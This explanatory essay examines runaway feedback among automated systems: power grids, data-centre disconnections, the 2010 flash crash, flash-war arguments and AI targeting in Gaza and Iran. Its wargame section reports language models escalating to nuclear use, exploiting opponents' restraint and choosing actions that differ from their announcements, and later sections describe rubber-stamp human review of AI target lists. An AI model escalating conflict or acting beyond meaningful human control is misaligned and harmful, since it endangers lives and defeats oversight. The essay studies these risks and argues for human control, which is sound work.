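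The elasticity of demand measures the combined response of all customers, and automated devices can make that response unusually abrupt. For example, suppose 10,000 electric cars each need two hours of charging at 7 kilowatts during an eight-hour night. If their owners start charging at random times, the cars draw an average of 17.5 megawatts. If every charger uses the same price forecast and picks the cheapest two hours, the cars draw 70 megawatts in those hours and nothing for the rest of the night.

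That extra demand may make those hours no longer the cheapest. A new forecast trained on the latest prices would then send all 10,000 cars to a different part of the night, where the same thing would happen. The patrol forecasts that alternated forever had the same fault. Random start times would break up the pattern. Chargers that each learned from experience to avoid crowded hours would also break it up, provided that only a few changed their plans at a time.

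Shared forecasts also stop errors from cancelling out. Suppose each charger's controller typically misjudges its load by 1 kilowatt, either up or down. If the errors are independent, most of them offset one another, and the total error for 10,000 chargers is typically about 100 kilowatts. If all the chargers run the same model and make the same error, the total is 10 megawatts, a hundred times as much. A manufacturer could cause such a common-cause failure overnight by sending the same faulty update to every device.

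### The data centres that left the grid

Large electricity users in Virginia have already disconnected from the grid together, with no forecasts or AI decisions involved. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line, and the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, found that all of this demand came from data centres that their own equipment had disconnected.

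After a fault, automatic switches usually reconnect a line to test whether the fault has cleared. This fault was permanent, so each test caused another short circuit. The switches at each end of the line made three attempts, partly synchronized with those at the other end, and the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. The grid's protection worked as intended every time, and no dip lasted longer than 66 milliseconds.

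Data centres run on batteries or flywheels during a short dip and usually return to the grid afterwards. Many also had a control that counted the dips. It typically moved the data centre to backup power after three dips within a minute and kept it there until someone reconnected it by hand. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, called this approach "3 strikes you're out". The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts then left the grid and did not return for hours.

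Disconnecting after three dips in a minute is sensible for one data centre, since the dips may well mean that worse is coming, but when many neighbouring data centres use the same rule, they all disconnect in the same second. Nobody had coordinated the data centres' counters with the switches that reconnect the line. A longer pause before the third test of the line would have kept the counters below three at that point, and NERC now advises grid companies to take such loads into account when they set these switches.

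The 2024 loss did little harm. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators brought it down by disconnecting capacitor banks, which raise voltage. But PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, reports another loss of about 1,500 megawatts in the same utility's area in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026.

### A second loss set off by the first

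That morning a conductor pulled free of its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line, and about 3,800 megawatts of load moved to backup power. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation for PJM, describes a feedback loop that was not in NERC's account of 2024. When the first data centres switched to backup power, the lines carried less power and the voltage rose, which caused more data centres to switch, much as high voltage had caused power plants to disconnect in Spain and Portugal the year before.

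The loop in Virginia was much weaker. Dominion, the local utility, gave preliminary figures of 2,970 megawatts for the first loss and 1,099 for the second. If the rise in voltage caused all of the second loss, each megawatt lost in the first stage led to the loss of another 0.37, well below the level at which a loop runs away. It is uncertain how much of the second loss the voltage rise caused. The two stages add up to more than Dominion's own total of 3,869 megawatts, and the second came ten seconds after another failed attempt to reconnect the line, which could have caused part of it. PJM's readings also show almost the full drop about a minute before Dominion's time for the second stage.

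Negative feedback then brought the voltage down. Capacitor banks disconnected (some automatically), nearby generators absorbed reactive power, and operators connected equipment that lowers voltage. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, and the data centres returned within half an hour. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres should not have disconnected from the grid over such a fault, adding, "we feel they are disconnecting too early."

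Training and running AI models accounts for a growing share of data-centre electricity demand. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* reports that PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 of them. If data centres keep the same protection settings, their next shared reaction could exceed 3,800 megawatts, even if no AI system ever controls grid equipment.

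### What the regulators did

NERC's first problem was a lack of information. In September 2025 it issued an alert asking grid companies how they dealt with large computing sites. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that the companies' modelling tools could not predict how 77% of the data-centre load that NERC evaluated would behave in a disturbance. Engineers cannot calculate the gain of a feedback loop that runs through a load if they don't know how that load will respond.

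On 4 May 2026, NERC issued its highest level of alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). The alert lists seven actions for grid companies, including collecting data centres' protection settings, testing sites before they open, installing fault recorders and setting up direct communication with the people who run the sites. Companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but faced no penalty for not taking the actions. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the urgency to load losses and oscillations that develop within seconds, too fast for operators to respond.

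FERC made the work compulsory on 16 July, six days before the largest loss. It ordered NERC to file binding standards for computing loads by the end of 2026 and a plan for further standards by March 2027, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. In October the draft rules still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators, according to Walton (2026) in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. They would apply to sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November.

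The plan for the first standards, which Wharton set out in August, covered connection requirements and modelling data. It did not specify how deep or how long a voltage dip a data centre must withstand before it may disconnect, although that setting was behind the losses in Virginia. NERC expected to cover it in a standard in 2027. PJM has asked FERC to approve its own rules sooner, citing the July event. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, objects to rules that single out one industry and wants any rules to reflect the limits of data centres' equipment. Staying connected through a dip carries some risk for a data centre's computers and cooling systems, so the dispute is partly about who should bear that risk.

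### Language-model agents and the grid

An agent operating a grid would have to take actions as well as forecast. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys language-model agents that store the result of each action for use in the next round. This creates a feedback loop, and the researchers warn that errors can accumulate over repeated rounds and that some actions cannot be undone. They describe such agents as "increasingly proposed" for power systems and other critical uses, which does not mean that utilities have deployed them.

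Much of the testing uses simulators and standard test problems. Al-Refai and colleagues find that this testing falls short of what real operation requires. They also find too few safety guarantees for conditions that differ from an agent's training, no standard way to evaluate trustworthiness, little formal verification or monitoring during operation, and inadequate human oversight.

A high score on a test network can mislead because a real grid runs continuously. An agent that made the right decision 99.9% of the time would have about a nine-in-ten chance of making no mistakes in a trial of 100 cases. If it made a decision every five minutes on a real grid, it would make a wrong one every three and a half days on average. Most of those mistakes might be harmless, but the trial would not have shown which ones.

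Checking each action in a simulator before taking it would prevent many errors, but this works less well with several agents. Suppose a power line has 30 megawatts of spare capacity, and two agents each plan to send another 20 megawatts through it. Each checks its plan against the current state of the grid and finds no overload. If both then act, the line is 10 megawatts over its limit. Amazon's automation failed in a similar way in October 2025, when a program relied on an out-of-date check. To prevent the overload, the agents would need to reserve capacity before using it, or a central system would have to approve their plans one at a time.

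### Could local agents bring down a grid?

Darius and colleagues argue that agents can cause failures that nobody could deduce from any single agent. They give the example of a mistake in a decentralized, AI-driven smart grid that causes a widespread blackout. They then develop a grid scenario with four patterns: herding among trading agents, tacit collusion (in which agents keep prices high without an explicit agreement), chaotic markets, and communication that the agents develop among themselves.

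Some of the steps from local agents to a blackout are well supported. The mathematics of the price loop shows that customers who each respond sensibly can together destabilize a market. The Virginia incident shows that thousands of megawatts can disconnect from a real grid within about a minute because separate owners chose similar settings, and that one group's disconnection can trigger another's. Traders already use AI in power markets, but this doesn't show whether their programs herd.

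The later steps remain hypothetical. Three of the four patterns concern the market, and a volatile or inflated price would not by itself cause a blackout. Prices could bring down a grid only if the agents' combined response were larger and faster than the operator's reserves could absorb, and protective equipment then spread the disturbance instead of containing it. PJM absorbed the sudden loss of about 3,800 megawatts. The price loop also weakens the claim that nobody could deduce the failure in advance. Anyone who knew how strongly customers and producers respond to prices could calculate whether the loop would settle, so the practical obstacle is missing data, as it was for NERC.

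No published investigation appears to have named a learned model or an AI agent as a cause of a power outage. The consultancy Gartner has forecast that AI will cause a national shutdown by 2028, but without published evidence. Investigations could miss some cases. If thousands of batteries acted on the same faulty forecast, a grid operator would see what looked like an ordinary surge in demand, and investigators would find the cause only if they obtained the forecasts from the supplier.

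## Automated military responses that provoke each other

Two opposing air-defence networks can form a feedback loop even if neither country wants to fight. Suppose software in country A detects more radar activity in country B and recommends putting A's missile batteries on alert. Software in B detects the alert and recommends moving B's batteries forward. A's software then treats that move as new evidence that B is preparing an attack, although B was responding to A. A's threat estimate looks accurate partly because A acted on it, as with patrol forecasts that match the records they helped to create.

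Police can correct crime records for the effect of patrols because they know where they sent their officers. A could make the same correction only if it knew how strongly B responds to an alert, which B has good reason to keep secret.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and meteorologist, worked on this kind of loop between the world wars. He described an arms race with two equations:

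dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of armament, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms, while a and b measure restraint, which comes mainly from the cost of weapons. The constants g and h represent grievances, which lead a country to arm even if its rival has no weapons.

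If the second country's arms, y, stayed fixed, the first country's arms, x, would settle at (ky + g)/a, where growth and restraint balance. One extra unit of arms in the second country therefore eventually adds k/a units in the first, and each of those eventually adds l/b units in the second. The original unit thus leads to kl/(ab) more units in the second country after one full loop, and this ratio is the loop gain. The race settles if kl is less than ab and runs away if it is greater.

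Suppose a and b are both 0.5 per year, both grievances are 1, and neither country starts with any arms. With k and l at 0.4, the gain is 0.16/0.25, or 0.64, and each country's arms level off at 10. With k and l at 0.6, the gain is 0.36/0.25, or 1.44, and both countries' arms grow without limit.

| Years | Each country's arms, k = l = 0.4 | Each country's arms, k = l = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
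| 10 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 63.9 |
| 30 | 9.5 | 190.9 |

If automation made every process in the model a thousand times faster, all four coefficients would rise by the same factor, so the gain would stay at 0.64 and the same column would apply. The race would still settle, but in days instead of decades. Uneven automation is more dangerous. If software doubles k and l while restraint still depends on politicians and diplomats, the gain rises fourfold, from 0.64 to 2.56.

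Richardson's model assumes that both countries see each other's arms perfectly, never run out of money and never think ahead. It has no threshold, such as the first shot, beyond which they behave differently. It also assumes that each country responds to its rival's arms by adding to its own. A country that backs down when its rival arms has a negative k, and if the rival still responds in the ordinary way, kl is negative and the race cannot run away. Deterrence depends on the possibility that a threatened country will back down. Applying the model to automated forces therefore requires knowing whether each side's software responds to pressure by escalating.

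### The market crash of 6 May 2010

The usual example of automated systems driving one another out of control is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell and recovered very quickly. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate American futures and share trading, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

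Worries about European government debt had already pushed prices down that day. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. When the company had made a similar sale before, partly by hand and partly with programs that considered price, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

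The first buyers probably included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very fast and rarely hold much for long. These firms built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. They were also buying and reselling, so they traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those minutes, a third of the market's volume. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

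That rule created a positive feedback loop through trading volume. If each contract the program sells leads to m trades within the next minute, counting its own sale, the program then sells another 0.09m contracts. The gain reaches 1 when m is about 11. The published totals aren't enough to calculate m, because they include trades unconnected with the fund. But contracts were changing hands quickly. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Standing offers to buy E-minis fell below 1% of their morning level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

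At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, and more of them offered to buy. The price steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 p.m. it was nearly back to its level before the drop. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., while prices were rising, so the recovery did not depend on stopping the original seller.

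Automatic pauses made price swings worse for some individual shares. Many trading firms' programs stopped when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for faulty data and other risks. That precaution makes sense for one firm, but so many firms stopped or cut back at once that some shares had almost no buyers left. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 p.m. levels, some at a penny or less and others at $100,000. The data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid together for much the same reason.

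### Who caused the crash, and what ended it

The regulators described the fund's sale as the trigger and the high-frequency traders as part of what followed. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) examined records that identified every account in the E-mini market. A 2014 version concluded that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. These firms tended to take the last contracts available at a price just before the price moved, which raised trading costs for all slower traders.

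In the *Journal of Finance* version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues report that the relationship between these firms' holdings and prices did not change when prices fell. This is compatible with the earlier conclusion. A program can follow one rule all week and do harm only on the day when other buyers have left, so an engineer who tested it in a calm market would have found nothing wrong.

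In 2015, the American government also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, accusing him of spoofing, which means misleading others by placing orders one intends to cancel. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) studied both waiting orders and completed trades, millisecond by millisecond. They considered it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders had caused the crash, because orders so far from the current price had little or no effect on later prices. The regulators' account was consistent with their data.

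Aldrich and colleagues were less sure that the five-second pause had ended the crash. Reports of trades in SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, had been arriving later and later, so some traders may have been looking at stale prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labeled as late, and prices immediately began to recover. The label appeared shortly after the pause, so either could have brought buyers back, or the pause may have helped to fix the reports. Aldrich and colleagues called this work preliminary. The timing makes it plausible that the pause ended the crash, but one crash isn't enough to tell what would have happened without it.

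### The flash-war argument

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applied the lesson of the crash to armies in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018). He argues that a force that reacts faster has an advantage, so each military has a reason to let machines make decisions that people make too slowly, and its rivals then have a reason to do the same. Eventually combat may become too fast for people to control. Some machine will make a mistake, and if nobody can step in, the responses to it could spiral into a conflict that neither government chose, which Scharre calls a flash war. Stock exchanges limit such spirals by halting trading, but battlefields have no equivalent.

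*Preventing a flash war*, a Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law paper by Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, explains why the machines might escalate even without a mistake. Software designed to maximize the chance of winning may rate escalation as the best immediate move for each side, even though both end up worse off. They distinguish machines that respond directly to one another from commanders who approve a machine's advice too quickly to judge it. However, they overstate the precedent by describing high-frequency trading as the main driver of the 2010 crash, a stronger claim than either the regulators or Kirilenko's team made.

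The pressure to automate has limits, because a government also loses if its own machines start a war it didn't want. But a government may have reasons besides speed to give up control. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarizes experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which suggests that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less power to call them off. A government that wanted its threats to be believed might then choose less human control, even if it had plenty of time to decide.

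Markets are an imperfect guide to armies. Trading programs interact with the same rivals all day, so their owners can learn from small failures. Opposing armies rarely fight, which gives loops fewer chances to start but also gives engineers fewer chances to find them. The exchanges could cancel the worst trades of 6 May after the market closed, but nobody can undo a missile strike. An exchange can also pause trading for everyone, while opposing armies have no common authority to stop them.

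Weapons also take time to arrive. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour needs 20 minutes to cover 300 kilometres. If each side fired only after the other's missile had landed, three strikes by each would take two hours, and leaders could use that time to stop the exchange. But a system that fired as soon as it detected a launch would remove most of the delay. The exchange would also end if both armies ran out of missiles, but by then they would have done the damage.

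### What armies can delegate

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) doubts that armies can automate as much as the flash-war argument requires. He distinguishes prediction, which machine learning does well, from judgement, which means deciding how much each outcome matters. A weather model can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much the person minds getting wet. Commercial AI succeeds where companies have plenty of representative data and agree on what they want the AI to do. Both conditions are hard to meet in war, which is rare, full of surprises and controversial even within one army.

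Machine learning works well only if the pattern to be learned does not change quickly. Lindsay points out that AI would undermine this condition if it sped up war. He also revives a warning from the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on software for America's planned missile shield. Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before a war. Programmers had often repaired military software in the field, but they would have no time to do so in a missile battle lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

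This is a good reason to expect automated war to work badly, but governments may try it anyway. Lindsay notes that competition between China and the United States encourages both to invest, and that defence contractors gain from overselling AI. If both sides deployed software that neither could test properly, an accident would become more likely.

Lindsay accepts that military automation can work on stable, well-defined problems, and close-range defence fits that description better than most of war does. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second that appears 15 kilometres from a ship arrives in 50 seconds, so the crew has a strong reason to let software fire. Shooting down the missile is negative feedback, because it removes the threat. The feedback becomes positive if the software mistakes a passing aircraft for an attacker, or automatically fires back at the launcher, and the other side's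 defences do the same. Two fleets a few kilometres apart with such rules could exchange several rounds before either captain understood the first. The flash-war argument is strongest here, because speed gives a real advantage and the weapons arrive almost at once.

The argument also applies to cyber operations, where attacks arrive almost instantly. A program that detected an intrusion could strike back within a second, perhaps at the wrong country, because attackers often route their traffic through other people's computers. Computer networks also have the plentiful data and common technical standards that battlefields lack. However, Lindsay observes that conflicts fought through espionage and subversion tend to be drawn out and indecisive. Even if two cyber programs entered a runaway loop, political leaders could still be left to decide whether to respond with missiles.

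### Wargames with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which RAND, an American research organisation, tested some of these ideas. Human players represented governments and signalled resolve by choosing how much autonomy to give their forces. The speed of the autonomous forces led to escalation that the players had not intended, which is the mechanism Scharre feared. But this was a single exploratory game, and the outcome depended on how its designers assumed the autonomous forces would behave.

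Erik Lin-Greenberg compared how people respond when an opponent destroys a drone and when it destroys a crewed aircraft in a similar situation. According to a summary in The Forge, an Australian military publication, he used wargames, surveys and discussions, and found that people retaliated less severely for the loss of a drone. This weaker response corresponds to a lower k in Richardson's model.

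The same essay in The Forge argues that drones nevertheless make escalation more likely, because leaders take risks with them that they would not take with a pilot's life. It cites a Russian fighter that collided with an American drone over the Black Sea in 2023 while trying to dump fuel on it. Both arguments could be right. Suppose a provocation sets off a chain of responses with a gain of 0.8, meaning each act is 0.8 times as large as the one before. The whole chain then adds up to five times the first act. If drones reduce the gain to 0.5, the total falls to twice the first act. But if they also make provocations three times as common, total hostile action rises from 5 to 6 times the size of the original provocation.

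### Language models in nuclear crises

In an early experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), copies of the same language model controlled all eight countries in a crisis game. All five models they tested showed some form of escalation. Developers have since replaced those models, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with human players in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the national security experts, and the wording of the scenario strongly affected their choices.

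Payne, of King's College London, used newer models and longer games. Each pairing of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. The models acted as leaders of two nuclear superpowers. On every turn, each model assessed the situation in writing, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

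The simulation also included accidents. Occasionally it replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and notified only that model. The opponent saw the action with no indication that it was unintended.

In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear signals such as raising an alert, a much lower level of escalation than using a weapon. The next table counts how often each model reached higher levels in its 14 appearances (12 against rivals and two in a game against itself).

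| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Gemini 3 Flash chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it in two games, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice to the maximum. The paper's main text makes clear that GPT-5.2 had selected a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, although some footnotes wrongly describe all-out war as its own choice.

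In Richardson's terms, the models responded strongly to each other and showed little restraint. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear moves, and only 18% of the time after tactical weapons were actually used. The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Their mildest choice was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices.

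Claude Sonnet 4 did not reliably de-escalate after describing a spiral in its written assessment. In one game, it wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for a first strike, and it de-escalated. In another, it described a dangerous spiral, then chose an expanded nuclear campaign because backing down would look weak.

Some of the escalation came from opponents exploiting restraint, rather than from fear of threats as in Richardson's equations. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it. Its opponents escalated because they expected no forceful reply, and it lost all four of these games against rivals. Making a system milder might therefore not stop escalation if its opponent's software exploits mildness.

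With deadlines, GPT-5.2 won six of eight games against rivals, and its median peak escalation rose from nuclear posturing to beyond the threshold for strategic threats. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe in one time frame may be dangerous in another. However, the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features. A fixed last turn also creates an artificial incentive to escalate, because the opponent cannot retaliate afterward. Two games ended with nuclear strikes exactly at the deadline.

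Payne's data also don't establish his claim that conflict speeds up when each side finds the other highly credible. He cites a game between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that turned nuclear on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as credible, and they played for 40 turns. Two copies of Gemini 3 Flash didn't rate each other as credible, yet their game turned nuclear on the first turn. Three games with three different models can't isolate the effect of credibility.

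### From simulated play to fielded systems

Researchers can use games like these to find failures that designers had not expected, and can change one condition and play again. Chance could account for some of the differences between models, since the 21 games were spread over seven scenarios. Payne has published his code and results, so others can check whether the differences recur in repeated runs.

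The games are much weaker evidence of how often fielded systems would escalate. Payne's instructions described one leader as unpredictable, and some scenarios included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not return. A model that followed these prompts would escalate partly because of them. The models also played heads of state, while a military is more likely to use software to identify targets, defend a ship or summarize intelligence. No people played the same games for comparison.

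The games also did not test the central claim about speed. Each side got one move per turn however long it took to decide, and the models wrote an average of about 2,400 words a turn. In a flash war, systems would act in less time than it takes to write a sentence. Testing the claim would require simulations in which faster software could move more often and human players had to intervene in real time.

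### Exchanges of force outside the laboratory

There appears to be no publicly documented case in which automated systems on opposing sides escalated fighting out of control by responding to each other without human decisions. Militaries rarely publish the records that would reveal such a case, and few opposing militaries have both automated their responses yet.

The closest cases in The Forge involve uncrewed aircraft and human decisions to retaliate. In February 2018, Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then attacked the airbase the drone had flown from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that attack, and Israel responded by striking Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. Each step crossed a limit that the previous step had not. The exchange ended after Russia intervened.

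After Iran destroyed an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike, then cancelled it less than an hour before it was due because he was concerned that it would be disproportionate and escalate the conflict. The United States instead launched cyberattacks against Iranian radar and missile sites. Trump had time to reconsider because people controlled the response, and an automated order to return fire would have removed that time.

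## Human approval of machine recommendations

Armed forces that use AI to choose targets usually respond to fears of runaway software by pointing out that a person approves each strike. That person is part of the feedback loop, like Wiener's signalman, and weakens the loop only by catching errors.

### How much a reviewer lowers the gain

If a reviewer stops a share c of errors before anyone acts on them, the loop gain falls from g to g(1 − c). Suppose g is 1.2, so errors would grow without review. A reviewer who catches 30% of them lowers the gain to 0.84, and the loop settles. If the reviewer catches 10%, the gain is 1.08 and errors still grow, but more slowly. To bring the gain below 1, the reviewer has to catch more than 1 − 1/g of the errors, which is about 17% here.

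The number of errors a reviewer catches depends on the time available for each case. Suppose each minute of checking gives a 5% chance of finding an error not yet found, and the reviewer spends seven hours a day on this work.

| Cases per day | Time per case | Errors caught | Gain after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7 minutes | 30% | 0.84 |
| 120 | 3.5 minutes | 16% | 1.00 |
| 210 | 2 minutes | 10% | 1.08 |
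| 1,260 | 20 seconds | 2% | 1.18 |

The number of cases changes from row to row, while the quality of the software and the skill of the reviewer stay the same. An army that buys software to produce recommendations faster, but hires no more reviewers, could therefore turn a stable feedback loop into a runaway one.

A second reviewer helps if they look at different evidence from the first. If each reviewer independently catches 30% of errors, together they catch 51%, which lowers the gain to 0.59. The second reviewer adds nothing if both read the same file and miss the same errors.

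### From surveillance to strike

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the American military, is used for most of the steps between surveillance and a strike. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes these steps. The system collects data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents. AI models label possible targets with yellow boxes, and analysts check the labels. A user can then select a target and compare the aircraft or other weapons available to strike it by distance, fuel and time. The user orders the strike and watches its effects through the same kinds of sensors.

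According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the system can also review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. The results of one strike then influence which targets the system recommends next, completing the feedback loop.

In systems that pick out people, a model scores each person by how closely they resemble known militants, and the army sets a threshold above which a person becomes a possible target. Lowering the threshold produces more targets, but the additional ones are generally less certain.

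### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israeli military has used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings as targets in Gaza, and has reportedly used another, Lavender, to identify people. Most of the claims about Lavender come from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the model learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

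About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's targets and found that 90% had links to Hamas. The officers said the army then let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that it was a man, before a separate assessment of the likely harm to civilians.

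That check could catch an error only if the person was a woman, so spending longer on it would not have protected men whom Lavender had wrongly marked. The officers said these men included police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and men who had the same name as a militant or used a militant's old phone.

If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it had no link to Hamas's military wing. The real number could be higher. One officer said the army lowered the threshold on days when it ran short of targets, and another source said the training data included civil defence workers. Officers also described commanders shouting for more targets, and this pressure could therefore have raised the error rate without any change to the software.

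One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending half an hour on each would take 18,500 hours, or about 23 eight-hour days for 100 analysts, a large but possible commitment in wartime.

The Israeli military rejects this account. Its statement, published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. The military says it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one, and that its rules require analysts to verify every target independently.

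The Israeli military's denial that it used AI to predict who was a militant is hard to reconcile with footage of a 2023 lecture obtained by +972 Magazine. The head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that ranked people by their similarity to known militants, with a threshold for attack. He also said that people made the final decisions. The evidence that the military scored people is therefore stronger than the evidence that officers approved targets in seconds, which comes from anonymous testimony.

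In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say the reports of seconds-long reviews were probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they attribute the Israeli military's use of Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Brief reviews and commanders' tolerance for error are compatible explanations, since a commander who accepts one error in ten has little reason to insist on long reviews. RUSI, a British defence think tank, points out in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders can't fully check the claims without access to the military's systems.

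The 90% and 20-second figures apply to Lavender, not the Gospel. The Israeli military said the Gospel identified enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, but critics called it unproven at best, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* expresses doubt that the Gospel was as sophisticated and autonomous as some reports suggested. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

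### Maven in the war with Iran

American officials have confirmed using AI in targeting. CSIS reports that the Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 users by May 2025 and that a Pentagon memo made it a permanent acquisition programme in March 2026. By then the United States was at war with Iran. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that American forces had used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of 342 a day.

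Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that work that usually took hours or days took seconds with AI, but that a person always made the final decision (quoted in Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). In that statement, he didn't say how long people spent on each decision or how often they refused approval. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

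The pace of the strikes is not enough to determine how carefully people reviewed the targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours of work, which 63 people could do in one eight-hour shift. Planners may also have chosen many of the targets before the war.

On the first day, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. American investigators reportedly found that American forces were responsible. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military base, and Klare reports that American intelligence had never updated its maps to show the change. According to a preliminary military assessment he describes, the school had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. However, officials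 told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and the role of AI remains unclear.

A reviewer who checked the school against the same map would have approved it, whether a person or a program had put it on the list. More time would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to check another source, such as recent satellite images.

### Do strike results return to the models?

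None of these accounts of Lavender, the Gospel or Maven shows that either military retrains its models on the results of strikes. Damage reports can affect new target lists without retraining. This would normally create negative feedback, because a destroyed target leaves the list. But if a damage report wrongly showed that a target had survived, the system could recommend another strike on it.

Scores for individual people could produce a more dangerous loop. The commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, wrote a book that describes a system much like Lavender without naming it. He lists signs that could raise a person's score, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house frequently.

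If analysts treated the software's marks as confirmed, wrongly marking one person as a militant would raise the scores of that person's contacts. If each wrong mark pushed an average of 1.2 more civilians over the threshold, the errors would multiply. Bombing could also raise civilians' scores directly. People who flee it have to move and may lose or share their phones, and a model might have learned in peacetime to treat such changes as suspicious. Nobody has shown that Lavender used these signs or treated its own marks as confirmed, so both loops are hypothetical.

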